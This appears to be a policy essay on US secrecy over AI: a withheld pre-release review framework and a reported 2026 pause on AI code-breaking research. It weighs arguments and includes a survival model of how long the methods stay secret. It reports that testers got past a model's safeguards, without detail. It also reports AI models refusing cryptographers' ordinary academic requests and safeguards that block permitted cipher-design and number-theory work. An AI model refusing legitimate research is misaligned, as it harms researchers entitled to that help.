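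Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October, which withheld all 60 pages that officials had found. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government cited an exemption for classified information, among others. In August, however, a White House official had told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

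### Arguments over secret tests

The best case for secrecy is that developers who know the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, which makes the result a poor measure of its real abilities. A list of the hacking skills the NSA looks for might also show foreign agencies what the NSA can already do. According to a column in Semafor, the main purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new hacking tools and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway.

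These arguments don't apply to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The companies under review have already seen the rules, so publishing them wouldn't help those companies cheat. Keeping the rules private puts everyone else at a disadvantage, because newcomers can't plan a release date around the 30 days if they don't know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from both left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

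The names of the trusted partners are a harder case. The government says it drew them from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the names would also tell thieves which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them.

### China and Britain

China's state secrets law lets officials classify scientific and technical information, and it binds companies and citizens as well as the government. A company that objected would have no independent court to turn to. China also controls exports of some algorithms, and since 2020 these have included the kind that recommends videos on TikTok. Yet Beijing has not used its broad powers to keep all its companies' best work secret, since DeepSeek was able to publish R1's weights and method.

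Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly concerns officials, government contractors and people who receive leaked official information. It does not cover a company's own AI research unless the work uses official secrets. The government can block publication of a patent application, as in the United States. British courts are more willing than American ones to stop publication in advance. In the 1980s they temporarily barred newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a former MI5 officer's memoir. In 1988, however, the country's highest court refused a permanent ban because the book was already on sale abroad.

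### What secrecy costs

The June order shows how secrecy weakens outside checks on safety. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that testers had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Independent researchers could have settled much of this by repeating the test, but they lacked the evidence and, for 18 days, access to the models. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country has no trusted, standard process for judging such risks. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the order also took the models away from people defending computer networks.

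Secrecy also slows research. Anthropic's models write most of its code, so engineers who cannot use the newest one have to build its successor with older tools. If a 30-day review set a company back a full month, it would use up one month of the American lead over China, which Epoch AI estimates at about seven months. The loss would probably be smaller, because staff can keep working with other models and a later release gives rivals less time to distil the new one.

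Public oversight suffers because people cannot challenge rules they have not seen. The safeguards that make licensing lawful, such as clear standards and the right to go to court, do little for a company that has never read the standards. Because the framework is voluntary, the government never has to formally refuse anyone, so courts have little to review. Protect Democracy's brief lists others who must make decisions without seeing the rules, including California legislators writing AI standards and investors choosing which companies to fund.

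The largest drawback may be the loss of foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that a control like the June order could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. He thinks American companies would struggle to recruit abroad if it lasted. Full classification would exclude even more people. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, but clearance rules do not, so a researcher from China or India with a green card would lose access.

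## The 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies stopped research on cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break ciphers, reportedly because the US government asked them to. A large quantum computer could break the public-key ciphers behind most secure websites, so NIST has published standards for post-quantum ciphers, which rest on different mathematical problems. Organisations expected to have years to switch, but then AI models found weaknesses in some of the old ciphers.

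### From the summer to 8 December

OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, as they confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and have since consulted it about what to disclose and when.

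Reports of the pause rest on unnamed sources. Nobody has confirmed it on the record, and the joint statement does not mention it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster on the mathematics than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

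Two people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI research on code-breaking. Google's work stopped in November, and one of the two sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Geo News' reprint of the Reuters report. The Information had first reported that OpenAI was keeping its AI away from the mathematics of code-breaking, and *The New York Times* later attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026).

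| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and government begin private talks | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google pauses its research | Two unnamed sources |
| 30 November | The press first reports a pause at OpenAI | Press report |
| 2 December | NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum ciphers | Official |
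| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm the weaknesses | Company statement |
| 6 December | The press reports that the NSA is weighing new rules | Two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | Anthropic restricts its customers; the NSA denies slowing technology | Official and company statements |

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected ciphers in use. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. In a calmer joint statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. That night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed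 the call to switch. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive code-breaking work. Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers. The NSA would see any significant finding first. The agency had shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not learn whether they would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

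CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* reports that two days later Anthropic barred its customers, with immediate effect, from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used ciphers. The same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that the government might reserve some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories.

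The NSA also replied to the reports that day. It told Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but helping the companies defend their models, research and people against foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), and it did not immediately answer a request for further comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*). The denial and the reports can both be true, since a company can stop work on ciphers while continuing its other research.

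### What is secret and what the news gives away

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. For some months even the existence of the weaknesses was secret, until the government chose to reveal it.

A few programmers can fix a software flaw in secret and then send the repair to everyone at once. Replacing a cipher is harder to do in secret, because each organisation has to find the old cipher in its own systems, including equipment that cannot take updates. Few will do that urgently without a reason, and the NSA cannot tell them what to replace without also telling foreign agencies where to look.

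Outsiders drew conclusions within a day. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects their reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public-key ciphers, was affected. Valsorda, the former Go security lead, studied the NSA's wording and omissions, then published a list of ciphers he thought were probably weakened and ciphers he thought were sound. On 7 December *The New York Times* named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

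The two companies have not confirmed which ciphers are affected, and none of this reveals a method. But a rival now has more encouragement than DeepSeek had when it set out to match o1. It knows that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and roughly which ciphers to examine. It also knows that two companies succeeded separately, so the result probably did not depend on one team's luck.

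Partial disclosure also leaves the public unable to judge the danger. The NSA urged immediate action while British and American officials said there was no immediate threat. Both messages are reasonable if the switch takes years and the danger is some way off, but people who cannot see the findings can rely only on the officials' tone. Bitcoin depends on public-key ciphers, and its price fell sharply after the warning.

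### The case for secrecy

Delay is most useful when defenders have a remedy and need time to apply it, and here the remedy, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish switching to it several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Others will take much longer. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells federal agencies to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible by 31 December 2030, a deadline that an executive order had already brought forward from 2035. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company that sells help with such changes, told Otto that the work would be hardest for critical infrastructure and organisations short of money or staff.

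Switching ciphers also protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can. Whoever learns the method could read anything they had recorded under a weakened cipher. A stolen password is useless once the customer changes it, but a diplomatic cable or a medical record can stay sensitive for decades, so keeping the method secret has value long after the switch.

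Some intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own, VandeHei reports. The companies' security is not good enough to keep out a determined state. Stopping a line of research leaves fewer new results to steal, but a company still has to guard the ones it already has.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts the government's authority in this field. He told a podcast that encryption was a special case because the government's interest was so strong, and that the government should decide who sees what, and when. His view helps to explain why the government has not visibly had to test its doubtful legal power over private research, though it is little evidence of whether the policy will work. The pause also binds all three leading American companies, so none of them falls behind the other two by complying.

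The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might have preferred to keep quiet and use the weaknesses itself, as it was able to do with differential cryptanalysis for at least 14 years. Instead it told everyone to switch, which also prompted its targets to do so. Perhaps it put defence first, or perhaps it expected others to find the weaknesses too soon for secrecy to be useful.

### The case against

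Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His argument is strongest against clearances and limits on American companies, which do not slow a laboratory in Beijing. It is weaker against withholding the methods, because even a few months' head start helps defenders who are already replacing their ciphers.

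Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite her for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the same paragraph, they announce tighter safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks.

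Her argument matters most for the new ciphers. Earlier in the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic openly published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that everyone is supposed to switch to. The work led to no practical attack, but the company was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, Otto reports. These results are separate from the secret ones, but they came from research much like the work that the companies have reportedly stopped. People need this kind of warning before they spend years installing a replacement.

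Anthropic's new rule bars its customers from similar work. Its safeguards cover attacks on today's standard ciphers, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols, according to the company's announcement, which Grubbs quotes. They apply even to customers in its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also block permitted work, including the design of new ciphers and some research in number theory.

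The company expects the change to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, or about one in 17,000. That figure does little to address the academics' objections, because cryptographers are a tiny share of the company's customers. If one session in 17,000 were cryptography research, the safeguards could block all of it and still match the estimate.

Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that AI models are already refusing his colleagues' ordinary academic requests, including some the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He thinks some American cryptographers will move to Europe, others will join AI companies to do increasingly secret work, and good foreign students will study elsewhere. He also thinks badly designed safeguards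 would hinder the engineers who now have to find vulnerable systems and design secure replacements. He made these predictions within a day of Anthropic's announcement, and his own work is at stake. The refusals are the best evidence so far, though he doesn't say how many there have been.

Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He wants open research and responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a problem before they tell the public. He also recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generated random numbers for encryption keys. The NSA had secretly influenced the NIST standard that included it, and NIST withdrew the algorithm after this became public in 2013. The episode matters for the proposed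 first look because companies would give their findings to an agency that has both exploited weaknesses and warned people about them, and no published rule sets how soon it would have to tell the defenders.

A clearance rule would affect the AI companies' foreign staff most. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. The Atomic Energy Act had the same effect on Americans without clearances, but nuclear weapons laboratories hired mostly citizens. AI companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research only to their American staff.

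### The odds of keeping the method secret

The survival formula can give a rough idea of how long a rival might take. The clock starts on 2 December 2026, the day of the warning. Suppose 200 insiders know the method and each leaks it at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, as in the earlier example. Two American companies found weaknesses within months, so suppose a developer with good enough models needs six months on average to do the same. Suppose also that two foreign developers are trying, which gives four expected discoveries a year once their models are good enough. If that takes *L* years, the chance that the method is still secret after a longer time *t* is

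exp(−0.2*t* − 4(*t* − *L*))

*L* is the hardest value to choose. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If the American models that made the discoveries already existed in the summer, those 90 days may have passed before the NSA issued its warning. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. The table covers all three possibilities.

| When foreign models become good enough | Median life of the secret | Chance of lasting until 30 June 2027 |
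|---|---|---|
| Already | 2 months | 9% |
| 90 days after the warning | 5 months | 24% |
| Seven months after the warning | 8½ months | 89% |

OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore finish their own switch in time, but federal agencies almost certainly will not. In every row, the chance that the secret lasts until the end of 2030 is less than one in a million. The exact figure means little, but the conclusion holds even if foreign developers are slower. If each needed two years on average instead of six months, the 90-day case would give the secret a 64 per cent chance of lasting until June 2027 and a 1 per cent chance of lasting until the end of 2030.

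Faster switching helps far more than tighter security. In the 90-day case, halving the leak rate raises the chance of reaching 30 June from 24 to 25 per cent. Finishing the switch by the end of March would raise it to 68 per cent, which is a good reason to switch the critical systems first.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A foreign developer with fewer chips might need much longer, especially if the work takes as much compute as VandeHei's account suggests. News of the discoveries might also bring in more teams and make each one faster. A state that found the method would probably use it quietly, so defenders might never learn that the secret was lost. They therefore cannot safely wait for a sign of its use before they switch.

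### Delay and lasting control

Withholding the methods is much easier to defend than pausing the research. Publishing now would give attackers the full methods at once, while withholding them does defenders little harm as long as they know which ciphers to replace. Outside scientists cannot check the results, but Whitehouse's confirmation suggests that at least one allied government has looked at them.

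The pause can reduce leaks but does nothing to slow foreign discovery, and the calculation suggests that leaks matter less than discovery once rivals have good enough models. It also sets back the companies' own research. One of Reuters' sources put the loss at Anthropic at nearly two months, about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. If the pause there began in mid-October, it would use up the whole 90 days by mid-January. The companies would keep some of their advantage in code-breaking, because their general models keep improving and they could resume with better ones. In the meantime, they learn nothing new about which old ciphers are weakest or whether the replacements will withstand attack.

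A pause of a few weeks is reasonable while companies secure their findings and agree with the government on whom to tell. The case for the pause weakens with each further month, unless the companies can at least resume testing the post-quantum standards. They could do so without revealing the secret methods, since the two companies say their secret findings do not affect those standards.

The proposed rules would last longer, and they depend on how few companies have the strongest models. If the NSA can get Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all to refuse to help with attacks on ciphers, it can for now keep most people from using the best AI for that purpose. That will end when someone releases an open model of similar ability, and in 2025 the best open models were only about three months behind the leaders. Until then, the limits fall mainly on academics and small companies, not on China, which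 has its own AI developers.

Of the three proposals, the first look would burden researchers the least, since OpenAI and Anthropic already report such findings voluntarily. It would be easier to justify if the NSA had a fixed deadline for passing each finding on to the people who must fix it. Clearances would have the biggest drawback, because foreign cryptographers whom American companies turned away could do the same mathematics for a company abroad.
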